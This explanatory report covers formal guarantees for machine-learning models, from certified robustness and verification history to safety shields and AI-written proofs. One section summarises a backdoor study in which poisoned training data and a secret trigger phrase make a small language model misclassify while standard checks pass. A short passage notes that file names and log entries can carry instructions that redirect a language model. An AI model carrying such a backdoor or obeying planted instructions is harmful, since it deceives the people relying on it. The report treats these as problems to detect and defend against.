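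Even with a fixed seed, the output still depends on the other terms. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical outputs only as long as M, D and T stay the same, so splitting the model across a different number of chips can change the answers. Joshi and colleagues add that a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) discuss agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and reacts to the results. An agent's behaviour also depends on web pages, databases and the time of day, which the seed doesn't control.

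### Whether fixed answers are desirable

Joshi and colleagues argue that language models shouldn't give fixed answers by default. Temperature zero shows only one of the many answers a model could give. Some methods of solving mathematical problems work better when the model samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer. Testing at temperature zero can also miss rare but dangerous answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one question in 1,000 when it samples, a tester who sees only its temperature-zero answers may miss it, because the tester is examining a different function from the one users get.

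This is a strong objection to testing one fixed answer per question, but not to repeatable computation. A server can sample varied answers and still reproduce each one from its seed. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 solutions to mathematics problems at temperature one, and each was identical when they repeated it in a different batch. A tester could use such a system to collect 1,000 varied answers and then reproduce a harmful one for the developers.

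Variation caused by server load has none of the benefits of deliberate sampling, because nobody chose it and nobody knows how likely each result is. It also changes the probabilities used for sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a token's probability changes with the other requests in the batch. They found significant changes for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller ones near 0 or 1. A proved limit on the probability of a harmful answer would have to allow for these changes. Gond and colleagues sensibly argue that audits and tests need repeatable answers, while creative writing usually doesn't.

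### Repeatable answers and neighbouring questions

A repeatable model, like a cryptographic hash, can still give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Joshi and colleagues found that models that seemed perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often failed when the wording changed slightly. Running the standard wording 1,000 times on a batch-invariant server would not have revealed these failures, because every run would have given the same result.

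Rounding alone changed an answer about Feynman from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", so the scores of the two continuations must have been almost equal. Batch-invariant kernels make the model choose the same continuation every time, but the scores remain just as close, and a slight change to the question could still reverse their order. A check like Murray's would fail here because the margin is smaller than the allowance for rounding. A user of the batch-invariant server sees only the answer and cannot tell how close the scores were.

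## What a proof about a model says about the world

Suppose that engineers have dealt with rounding, and the alarm on the ward computes exactly the function that someone analysed. It then certainly sounds for every pair of readings with x1 of at least 0.4 and x2 of at least 0.7. But that is a fact about pairs of numbers, and the nurse wants to know about a patient. The full inference runs like this:

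1. The model has property P for every input in a set S.
2. The input for this case lies in S.
3. Property P captures what matters for the decision.
4. The input represents the case.
5. Therefore people can rely on the prediction for this case.

A verifier can establish only the first line. The next three are premises about the world, and any of them can be false even if the proof is valid.

### Three premises that a proof leaves open

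It is often easy to check whether an input lies in S. The alarm's program needs only two comparisons to check whether a patient's readings are in the range the proof covers. Checking is harder if S consists of foggy versions of known views of a road, because a car in fog has no clear picture of the same moment to compare with.

Whether P captures what matters depends on what the ward needs. An alarm that never stops sounding also has the property that the staff proved, because it sounds for every patient with x1 of at least 0.4 and x2 of at least 0.7, but they would soon switch it off. Ruling out such an alarm requires a second property, such as silence for every patient with both readings below 0.2. The invented alarm has that property too, since its score stays below −0.6 for those patients, but only a clinician can say whether 0.2 is the right limit.

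The input can also misrepresent the patient. Suppose the true readings are (0.9, 0.9), which give a score of 0.8, but the second sensor slips and reports 0.2. The score for (0.9, 0.2) is −0.95, so the alarm does not sound. Both reported readings are in the domain, and the program computes the correct score for them.

A certificate can cover small errors of this kind. If each sensor is accurate to within 0.05, the true readings lie within 0.071 of the measured ones in straight-line distance. The certified radius at (0.4, 0.9) is 0.118, so the alarm would also sound for the true readings. But the 0.05 figure has to come from tests of the sensor, and it doesn't hold for a sensor that has slipped.

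### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists argued about this inference long before anyone verified a neural network. In the 1970s, many hoped to prove that programs were correct, meaning that they met a formal specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the project was bound to fail.

De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, restating it, using it and connecting it with other results, and that formal steps alone don't produce this confidence. They describe two groups of topologists who had proved contradictory results about the same object. Neither group found an error in the other's proof, and only a third proof shifted opinion toward one of the results. They argued that the verification of a real program is so long and dull that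 nobody would read it, so people could never come to believe it in this way.

Machine-checked proofs have weakened this argument. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so people need to trust the checker but don't have to read the proof. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever approve a real program of any complexity, but the machine-checked proof in *Vosti* covers software that serves language models.

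De Millo and colleagues had a second argument, which has lasted. No formal proof can cover the step from people's informal idea of what a program should do to a formal specification. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. A programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe it is or what happens outside its limits. Belief in the proof can even do harm. Euclid, a language for verified programs, reminded De Millo and colleagues of the Titanic, because its designers made no special provision for handling errors at run time, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't have any.

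The journal printed replies in November 1979 under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, accepted the gap. He distinguished program correctness, which means that the program satisfies its specification, from specification correctness, which means that the specification is what the users wanted. Only program correctness can be proved, and Maurer thought that specification errors were usually more common. A verified program would fail like an employee who follows every rule to the letter and sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had ruled that out. Maurer also pointed out that a correctness proof defines the inputs it covers, so a program can check that its input is covered before it proceeds.

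Other letters sided with De Millo and colleagues. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall any case where a proof would have helped. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which 40% of maintenance time went on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Joshua Turner argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program and can contain mistakes like any other, so a verifier can show only that two encodings agree.

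Leslie Lamport disagreed and compared a program that nobody has shown to be correct to a conjecture. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor*, he complained that the 1979 paper had compared sensible engineering without verification with an unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters. That is a fair criticism. The gap between needs and specifications limits what a proof can establish, but it is no reason to skip the proof, because a program can also fail to meet a good specification.

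In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asks whether a proof of correctness would have prevented a 1960 false alarm in which an American early warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. Ladkin (1996) also discusses the incident in *Limiting Program Verification*. A proof would not have prevented it if nobody had thought of the moon and the specification therefore treated such radar echoes as missiles. The echo was real, and the program could have processed it exactly as specified. The blogger egdaylight finds the same message in the work of the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

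Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that logic can settle the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure, whereas a program is a causal model of that structure. He concluded that a general and completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory. In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the same journal, critics replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Ladkin gave a short counterexample in a 2019 message titled *Fetzer*. If a specification is trivially true, every program that runs on real hardware provably meets it.

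Ladkin's counterexample refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but it uses a specification that every program meets, which is useless to anyone relying on a program. Fetzer's distinction between a structure and a machine is sound, and rounding errors are a common example of it. A proof about a running program therefore needs assumptions about the hardware, which engineers can write down and test.

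### When nobody can write the specification

Most of this dispute concerned programs whose purpose somebody could write down, however badly. The railway's pay rates, for example, existed on paper. De Millo and colleagues mentioned one exception, SYNCHEM, a program that worked out how to make organic chemicals. The program counted as successful if it produced the chemical, and they couldn't see how anyone could formalise that standard.

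Learned models are mostly like SYNCHEM. Developers train a model on examples because no one can state the rule it should follow, so the examples stand in for a specification. A program's written specification can differ from what people need, but for a learned model most of what they need was never written down. A proof can cover only parts of it, such as a limit on how steeply the output changes with an input, or a fixed direction for that change. People can dispute each of these properties, as they do with monotonic constraints, but no list of them amounts to "recognises patients who are about to deteriorate".

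A specification can capture more of the task when a network controls something physical. Bollig's example is a requirement that whenever a quantity reaches a critical threshold, it soon drops back below. Such a requirement covers the system's behaviour over time, so a proof also needs a model of how the surroundings respond to the network.

Errors in the purpose of a learned model may also take longer to find. A doctor who sees a low risk score has no correct score to compare it with, and may learn of the error only when the patient gets worse. Hill thought users invariably notice a wrong specification very quickly, which is plausible for a payroll because employees know what they should earn.

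De Millo and colleagues also argued that checking a program against a specification has value only if the two have independent origins. The usual robustness certificate doesn't meet this condition. It shows that the predicted class stays the same as the one the model gave for the original input, so the verifier is checking the model against the model's own answer.

### Stable and wrong

A large certified radius is not evidence that a prediction is correct. The invented alarm stays silent at (0.9, 0.4), where its score is −0.45. Suppose the patient there is in danger. The certified radius is about 0.18, so the alarm also provably stays silent for every patient within that distance, including any others in danger. This radius is larger than the 0.118 at (0.4, 0.9), where the alarm correctly sounds.

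Brau and colleagues explain that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer while the model is running, and that no current approach is close to providing that access. Certified robust accuracy includes correctness only because people have already labelled the test cases. For a new patient, the program can compute the certified radius but cannot determine whether the prediction is right.

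A classifier can make a mistake because its output is stable. Suppose that a hairline fracture darkens 40 pixels of a black-and-white X-ray by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The straight-line distance between the images with and without the fracture is 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63. If a classifier labels the intact bone correctly with a certified radius of 1, it must also label the broken bone intact. If the test set contains only the intact image, this certified prediction counts as a success and raises the classifier's certified robust accuracy.

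Text has the same problem. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for language models that measure the distance between inputs by the number of edits. Deleting one word turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". A triage model with a certificate that covers this edit would give both patients the same priority. But rewording the sentence without changing its meaning may take a dozen edits, which puts the new version far outside the certified radius.

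A distance is suitable for a certificate only if inputs close together should get the same answer. This is often true for sensor noise of a known size. For other changes, someone who knows the task has to judge whether it is true, and the right radius may differ between inputs.

### Fog, night and distance

Unlike the fracture, fog and nightfall leave the right answer unchanged but move the image a long way. For example, if all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image are 0.5, which makes it plain grey, halving the brightness moves it by a straight-line distance of 97. The larger of LipNeXt's two radii was 1.

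A larger ball would not help. A ball of radius 97 around the grey image also contains every picture made by repainting a quarter of the frame in pure black and white, which is enough to add a pedestrian to an empty road. The right answer changes inside the ball, so a classifier certified over the whole ball would be wrong somewhere in it.

The alternative, as in the steering study, is to build S from the physical change. For dimming, S can contain the images

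(1 − t) × original, with t from 0 to 0.5.

This is a line through the space of images, and it contains no repainted pictures. A common formula for fog works in a similar way:

foggy pixel = k × clear pixel + (1 − k) × fog colour, where k = e^(−β × distance).

Here the distance is from the camera to the object, and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02 per metre, the fog lets through 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away and 37% from an object 50 metres away. If the distances are known, β is the only unknown.

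Such a set is much closer to what drivers care about, but the formula is now in doubt, as Ghalan and colleagues found when they tried a standard one for fog. A real photograph also never lies exactly on such a line, because camera noise changes many pixels slightly. S therefore needs a small ball around each of its points, which brings back all 150,528 unknowns, although each can vary only a little.

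Physical sets and distance balls can thus be used together. The sets cover large changes that someone has foreseen, and the balls cover small ones that nobody can list. Neither covers a large change that nobody has foreseen, such as a plastic bag over the lens.

### Failures that records of predictions cannot reveal

Tests can also miss the gap between a model and the world. For example, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a sound model and a compromised one can pass exactly the same checks on their predictions.

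The proof uses an input that is always 0 in the test data. Suppose the invented alarm has a third input, x3, for a sensor that the ward has not yet connected. Alarm A ignores x3, while alarm B subtracts 8 × x3 from the score. Every past patient has x3 = 0, so the two alarms have given identical scores for all of them. Once the ward connects the sensor and x3 reaches 1, alarm B no longer sounds.

The theorem covers any check, such as accuracy, calibration or conformal coverage, that depends only on how inputs, true answers and predictions are distributed in the certification data. No such check can do better than chance at telling the two models apart, because that distribution is the same for both. The theorem also assumes that conditions later change and activate the unused input. Shakhovska and colleagues say they prove only that such pairs of models exist, not that models in use typically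 have such an input.

A second theorem relaxes the first assumption. If the input varies slightly in the test data, the checks differ slightly too. In a simulation, the difference in coverage stayed below 0.005 until the input's standard deviation exceeded 0.1.

The mathematics is simple, since two functions can agree on some inputs and differ on others, as the two alarms did when they agreed on all past patients but not at (0.9, 0.4). The theorem adds a precise list of the checks that cannot help, however much data of the same kind the tester collects.

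Shakhovska and colleagues propose a second check, this one of the model's inner workings. It measures how strongly the output depends on each input and compares this profile with a reference profile. This report calls the difference "drift" (S in their notation). A model passes if its drift is at most 0.20.

They tested this on 30,066 messages from Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine, with a simple model that predicts from the text which messages people will forward widely. An attacker adds a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded messages in the training data, so that the model learns to rely on it, and then adds the cue to other messages. As the share of altered training messages rose from 0 to 80%, the model's error rate on the attacker's messages rose from 28% to 88%. Coverage stayed at its target of 90%. Accuracy on validation data that contained the cue rose from 73% to 89%,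 so a developer would have thought the model was improving.

The drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and Shakhovska and colleagues stress that it was the only measure to follow the attack. But 0.18 is below their limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 2,400 unaltered messages had the same drift. The comparison also needs a reference profile from a model known to be clean, which a developer with poisoned data may not have.

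In a further test, Shakhovska and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on messages with a secret trigger phrase. When the phrase was in 20% of one class, the attack worked 99% of the time, while coverage on clean messages hardly changed. The internal check also failed, because it measured the influence of words in clean messages, which don't contain the trigger phrase. They report this as a limit of their method.

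Their other experiments are meant to show that each check detects problems the other misses. Coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May as the topics of the messages changed, while the drift responded only to the amount of training data. But the drift could not have responded to new topics, because it depends on the model's weights, which stayed the same from month to month. When the training set shrank from 4,000 messages to 300, ordinary accuracy fell from 87% to 72%, so a check on predictions would have revealed the shortage of training data too.

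### What the theorem means for proofs about inputs and outputs

Shakhovska and colleagues include certified robustness among the checks that fail according to their theorem. That doesn't follow from their definition, because a certified radius depends on the model's output for inputs that are not in the data. At (0.4, 0.9) with x3 = 0, alarm A has a Lipschitz constant of 2.55 and a certified radius of 0.118, while alarm B has a constant of 8.40 and a radius of 0.036.

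A proof can tell the two alarms apart if it covers the right set of patients. Let S contain all patients with x1 of at least 0.4, x2 of at least 0.7 and any x3 from 0 to 1. Alarm A's lowest score is 0.1, so it sounds for every patient in S, but alarm B's score can be as low as −7.9, so it fails to sound for some of them. If S is limited to patients with x3 = 0, both alarms pass, and the proof is no better than the records at telling them apart.

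A guarantee stated only in terms of inputs and outputs can therefore expose this kind of failure if S includes inputs people have not seen and P states what should happen on them. Someone has to decide that x3 should not silence the alarm. Reading the weights shows that alarm B uses x3, but not whether it should. If the new sensor detected that a patient had already been moved to intensive care, alarm B might be the better one.

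The theorem is similarly limited when a company keeps its model's weights secret. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that outsiders who have only records of predictions cannot certify such a model against these failures, and they recommend audits at the company or by a trusted third party. An outsider who can send the model new inputs can learn more than the records show. Setting x3 to 1 takes a single query, but a secret trigger phrase is much harder to find because there are far too many phrases to try.

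## Guarantees around models too large to analyse

Large language models, and the similar models that steer some robots from camera images, are far too large for current verifiers, as Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) note in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. Engineers can still get a guarantee by building a system around the model and proving a property of that system. In the simplest case, a few lines of code keep a score between 0 and 100.

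In general, let m(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let the system's output be

F(x) = g(x, m(x)),

where g is code that someone can analyse. Suppose they prove that g(x, u) has a property for every x in some set and every u that the model could possibly output. Then F has the property too, whatever m is.

For example, a ward might buy an alarm that runs on an enormous network and add a rule that the alarm also sounds whenever either reading is at least 0.9. The alarm then sounds for every patient with a reading that high, even after the supplier replaces the network. The rule guarantees nothing for patients whose readings are both below 0.9.

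### Checking every input and storing the mistakes

If a model has few enough possible inputs, a computer can run it on all of them. This requires only the model's outputs, so the size of the network matters much less than the number of inputs.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. ACAS X, the planned successor to the system that now warns pilots of other aircraft, looks up its advice in a table that engineers computed from a probabilistic model of encounters. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte. Small networks can store most of the advice in less space, but they get some entries wrong.

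Christensen and colleagues worked with two simplified systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They built a safety net for each as follows:

1. They allowed each input only a limited number of values. An HCAS network receives one of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, which makes 53,792 combinations. There are 40 such networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to closest approach. Each of the nine VCAS networks has 4,053,465 combinations.
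2. They trained the networks on the whole reference table. They needed no separate test set, because the networks only have to memorise the table.
3. They ran every network on every combination and compared its advice with the table. Wherever the two differed, they stored the right advice in a table of corrections.
4. In use, the program rounds the inputs to the nearest combination and looks for it among the corrections. It runs the network only if it finds no entry.

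| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network advice that was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size with the networks | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

With the corrections, both systems match the reference table on every combination. The aircraft needs only one answer per second, so both are fast enough. A worse network would give the same guarantee but need more corrections.

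The saving in memory is much less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, but ACAS X covers far more situations. HCAS, for instance, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list with one byte of advice per combination would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. At full scale, each horizontal network would have about 1.2 billion combinations, over 20,000 times as many as now, and they expect the safety net to be considerably larger.

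The guarantee also covers only the listed combinations. Suppose a ward wants the invented hospital alarm to sound whenever the two readings add up to more than 1, and rounds each reading to the nearest tenth. That leaves 121 combinations. The alarm is wrong on 16 of them, including (0.9, 0.4), and 16 corrections fix them. But the program treats a patient at (0.54, 0.54) as (0.5, 0.5), where the readings add up to exactly 1, so the alarm stays silent. Without the rounding, the score would have been 0.08 and the alarm would have sounded.

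In HCAS the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift one by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier safety net by other researchers avoided this problem by using verifiers to check whole boxes of inputs, but that again limits the size of the network. The check also has to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft's computer, or a network could make a mistake in flight that has no correction.

Even a perfect safety net guarantees only agreement with the table, including where the table's advice is bad. Most learned models have no such table.

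### A shield that replaces unsafe actions

Some wrong actions are easy to recognise, even though nobody can list the right action for every camera image. Corsi and colleagues use this to get a guarantee for robots by splitting the control system in two. A large controller, in one version a vision-language model with about 256 million parameters, turns the image and the user's instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module, with two layers of 32 units, combines that list with readings from separate safety sensors and chooses the action.

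The indoor robot can turn left, turn right or move forward, and its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions. One of its five rules forbids moving forward when the three middle readings are all 0.2 metres or less. A verifier looks for regions of the safety module's inputs where the module obeys the rules whatever list the controller sends. Inside those regions, the module obeys the rules even if the controller completely misreads the image or the instruction.

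The robot carries out the module's choice directly when the module's inputs lie in a certified region. Elsewhere, a shield checks the chosen action against the rules and replaces it if it breaks one. The table shows simulation results, where a violation means a collision or a breach of the safety limits.

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
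|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arena | 99.4% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 1.3%, 0% |
| Indoor, vision-language model | 91.2% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 2.7%, 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 1.6%, 0% |

With the vision-language model, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small. The shield replaced only 1.13% of that robot's actions. Without the shield, violations had occurred in 2.7% of its runs, so the shield apparently also spoiled many runs that would have succeeded.

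They then tried a version of the indoor system on a real robot. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield, but collisions fell from 27.8% of runs to none when the shield was on. With only 18 shielded runs, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate from these tests alone is about 15%, so most of the confidence in the shield has to come from the rules and the proof.

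The proof is partly statistical because the verifier samples points instead of covering each region completely. In the simulations, its settings gave 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region. A robot could still spend much of its time in that 0.5%. Checking every action would remove this risk, and here it would take only a few comparisons per step. Certified regions are more useful when finding a safe replacement is slow, as it can be for continuous movements. Developers can also use them before deployment to see where the shield might interfere.

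The rules leave gaps. They forbid all three actions when obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both sides, and the robot has no command to stop. A missing laser reading counts as 3 metres of clear space, so a failed sensor can prevent a rule from applying. The rules cannot cover some hazards at all. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup near the edge of a table, which the robot could recognise only from the camera image. Rules about obstacles also cannot ensure that the robot goes to the right place.

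### Taking advice without depending on it

When no single action is dangerous but relying on a bad forecast is expensive, an algorithm can use the forecast and still keep the cost within a fixed limit. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods, with the choice between renting and buying as its worked example.

Suppose a ward needs an extra monitor for an unknown number of days. Renting costs 1 per day and buying costs 100. If the ward knew the number of days in advance, it would rent for fewer than 100 and otherwise buy on the first day. A model can forecast the number, but a ward that blindly follows the forecast might pay 100 for a monitor it needs for one day, or rent one for years.

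The ward can instead follow the forecast only partly. If the forecast is 100 days or more, the ward rents at first and buys at the start of day 50. If the forecast is shorter, the ward waits until day 200 to buy. In both cases, it buys only if it still needs the monitor.

| Forecast | Days needed | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 150 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
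| 100 or more | 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Under 100 | 200 | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

These are the worst cases. When the forecast is for long use, the ward pays 149 only if it needs the monitor for at least 50 days, so the lowest possible cost is at least 50. When the forecast is for short use, the ward pays only rent for up to 199 days, which is less than twice the lowest possible cost. If it needs the monitor for longer than that, it pays 299, and the lowest possible cost is 100. The ward therefore always pays less than 3 times the lowest possible cost, and less than 1.5 times if the forecast is right.

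The ward can adjust how much it trusts the forecast by choosing a number λ between 0 and 1. It buys on day 100λ after a long forecast and on day 100/λ after a short one, with both rounded up. The limit is 1 + λ if the forecast is right and 1 + 1/λ however wrong it is. With λ = 0.1, these limits are 1.1 and 11. With λ = 1, the ward ignores the forecast, and both limits are 2. For large purchase prices, no deterministic rule can noticeably improve one limit without worsening the other. The ward has to choose λ before it knows whether the forecast is right, so a low value makes sense only for a model with a good record.

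The proof doesn't depend on the model, so the forecast could come from a simple formula or a language model, and retraining either would not require a new proof. But the guarantee covers only the cost of the monitor, not the cost of running the model, and the forecast can still be completely wrong.

Guarantees like this for each part of a system don't automatically combine into a guarantee for the whole. Suppose another program schedules the ward's patients so that they need the monitor for 150 days, when a better schedule would need it for only 30. The ward pays 149, which is within 1.5 times the lowest cost of providing a monitor for 150 days but almost five times what the better schedule would have cost. Zhao and colleagues show that a limit for the whole system requires further facts about how each part changes the problem passed to the next.

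### Why free text resists these methods

A safety net, a shield and a purchase rule all rely on something that ordinary code can check, such as a table entry, a distance or a price. Such code can rarely check whether a piece of writing is good.

Code can control the form of a text. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) describe methods that give zero probability to any output that would break a constraint, for instance by restricting a language model's output to a grammar. A hospital could use such a method to limit a model's answers to "urgent", "routine" or "send home", but the model could still answer "send home" for a patient who is having a heart attack.

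The guarantees for algorithms that take advice don't extend to free text either. Zhao and colleagues note that free text has no standard measure of error, and no result in their survey provides a guarantee for it. A program can extract a number of days from a language model's answer and use it in the purchase rule, but the guarantee then covers only the money spent, not whether the answer is correct. The probability the model assigns to a string of words can't replace a guarantee, because it isn't the probability that the words are true.

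Mathematics is an important exception because software can check a proof, whereas no such checker exists for a discharge letter or a legal opinion. Chiatti and colleagues point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any invalid step. An unreliable model will find fewer proofs, but the checker won't accept a false one. A person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

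When a model is too large to analyse, engineers can still limit the actions its text leads to. Zhao and colleagues warn that file names and log entries can contain instructions that redirect a language model. If the surrounding program lets the model draft payments but gives it no way to send them, hidden instructions can't make the model send one, though the draft may still be wrong.

### AI-written proofs of the surrounding code

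Each of these guarantees also depends on ordinary software. A bug in the shield's code, for example, could let a forbidden action through. Proving that software is free of such bugs used to take experts years, but AI systems now write these proofs on a large scale.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, into specifications and proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

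Claude is far too large to analyse, but nobody has to trust it here because a separate program, Rocq, checks every proof. The specifications were unusually easy to agree on, since nobody wants a library to crash. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover only the stated properties and inputs, for programs that do one thing at a time in a simulated Linux environment.

Google DeepMind has proved a more specific property, that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million about the compiled code, and they flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

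The same methods could prove that a shield applies its rules to every action. They don't help with the network that proposes the actions, because there is no specification of what that network should do.

Another recent type of proof shows that a particular model, even a very large one, produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test of FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, on a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and a computer can check it in 17 seconds, but producing it takes about 72 times as much GPU time as an ordinary reply. A hospital could use such a proof to check that its supplier had not replaced the model the hospital tested with a cheaper one. The proof covers only a single reply and doesn't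 show that the reply is correct.

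## Whether high-stakes decisions call for such guarantees

Engineers can get a guarantee about a small network, a network built for the purpose, or a system built around a very large network. To get one, they usually have to accept lower accuracy or a narrower choice of models. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### The argument from stakes

The case for demanding a guarantee runs like this:

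1. Some errors are so costly that they matter even if they are very rare.
2. A test on a finite sample cannot show that such errors are rare enough.
3. If a model's response is analysable, someone can prove that it will never make some of these errors.
4. Therefore, where the stakes are high, people should prefer a model with an analysable response.

Few people dispute that some errors matter even if they are rare. Whether a test can rule them out depends on how rare they have to be and how many cases the testers can collect. A proof can exclude only errors that someone has specified. A model with such a guarantee may also make more mistakes of other kinds, so the conclusion that high-stakes decisions call for guarantees assumes that those mistakes don't outweigh the benefit.

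### A choice between two models

Suppose a hospital can buy either of two invented models, A and B. In 10,000 decisions, A makes 800 ordinary errors and B makes 1,000, and each of these costs 1 unit. There is also a catastrophic failure that costs 10,000 units. B's developers have proved that B cannot fail in this way. A can, at an unknown rate q per decision. The expected costs for 10,000 decisions are

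A: 800 + 10,000 × 10,000 × q

B: 1,000.

The two are equal when q is 2 in a million. Above that rate B is the better choice, and below it A is.

| A's rate of catastrophic failure | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance that a test of 10,000 cases contains no such failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 900 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 2 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10 in a million | 1,800 | 1,000 | 90% |
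| 100 in a million | 10,800 | 1,000 | 37% |

At 10 failures in a million, A costs nearly twice as much as B, yet A would look better in nine tests out of ten. By the 3/n rule, showing that q is below the break-even rate takes about 1.5 million cases without a failure.

More generally, let d be the difference between the two rates of ordinary error, here 0.02, and let C be how many times worse the catastrophic failure is than an ordinary error. The break-even rate is d/C, and a test needs about 3C/d cases without a catastrophic failure. If the failure were 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, the test would need 15,000 cases, which a large hospital could collect. If it were a million times as bad, the test would need 150 million. Testing therefore fails when the worst error is far worse than an ordinary one and cases with known outcomes are scarce, so high stakes alone don't rule it out.

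Failing to rule out a high q does not show that q is high, and the hospital still has to choose. Because the expected cost rises in proportion to q, the choice depends on the average of the rates the hospital considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely will expect a rate of about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean cases. That is 50 times the break-even rate, so they should choose B until A has passed about 500,000 cases. An engineer might instead have good reasons to be 99% sure that A never fails in this way, and assign the remaining 1% to a rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected rate is then 1 in a million, which favours A, but raising the 1% to 5% would favour B.

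B's proof may also fail to hold on the ward. If the chance of that is 1%, and B would then fail as often as A, B still prevents 99% of the expected failures. A gap in the specification can matter more. If half of the catastrophic failures begin with a faulty sensor, which the proof does not cover, B prevents only the other half and is the better choice only if A's rate is above 4 in a million.

The hospital may be able to avoid the choice. If ordinary code can recognise the dangerous situation, engineers can put a rule around A, like the rule that sounds an alarm whenever a reading reaches 0.9. If the rule adds 50 ordinary errors, A's total is 850, and the catastrophic failure is as impossible as it is for B. High stakes are therefore a reason to want a guarantee about the whole system, but a reason to want an analysable model only where the code around the model can't provide that guarantee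 more easily.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Critics of the demand for understandable models often point to medicine. Doctors had evidence that aspirin and lithium worked, but they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear because the physics of bridges is well understood, but nobody understands most diseases that well.

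Treatments based on plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. A series of trials proved them wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial, those who took it developed more lung cancer and died more often than those who did not.

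The critics conclude that a hospital should use trials to find out how well a model does a particular task compared with the alternatives. Choosing a less accurate model also harms patients. In the hypothetical comparison of models A and B, suppose A's catastrophic failure rate is 1 in a million. Over a million decisions, B prevents one catastrophe on average but makes 20,000 more ordinary errors, so patients are worse off with B by 10,000 units.

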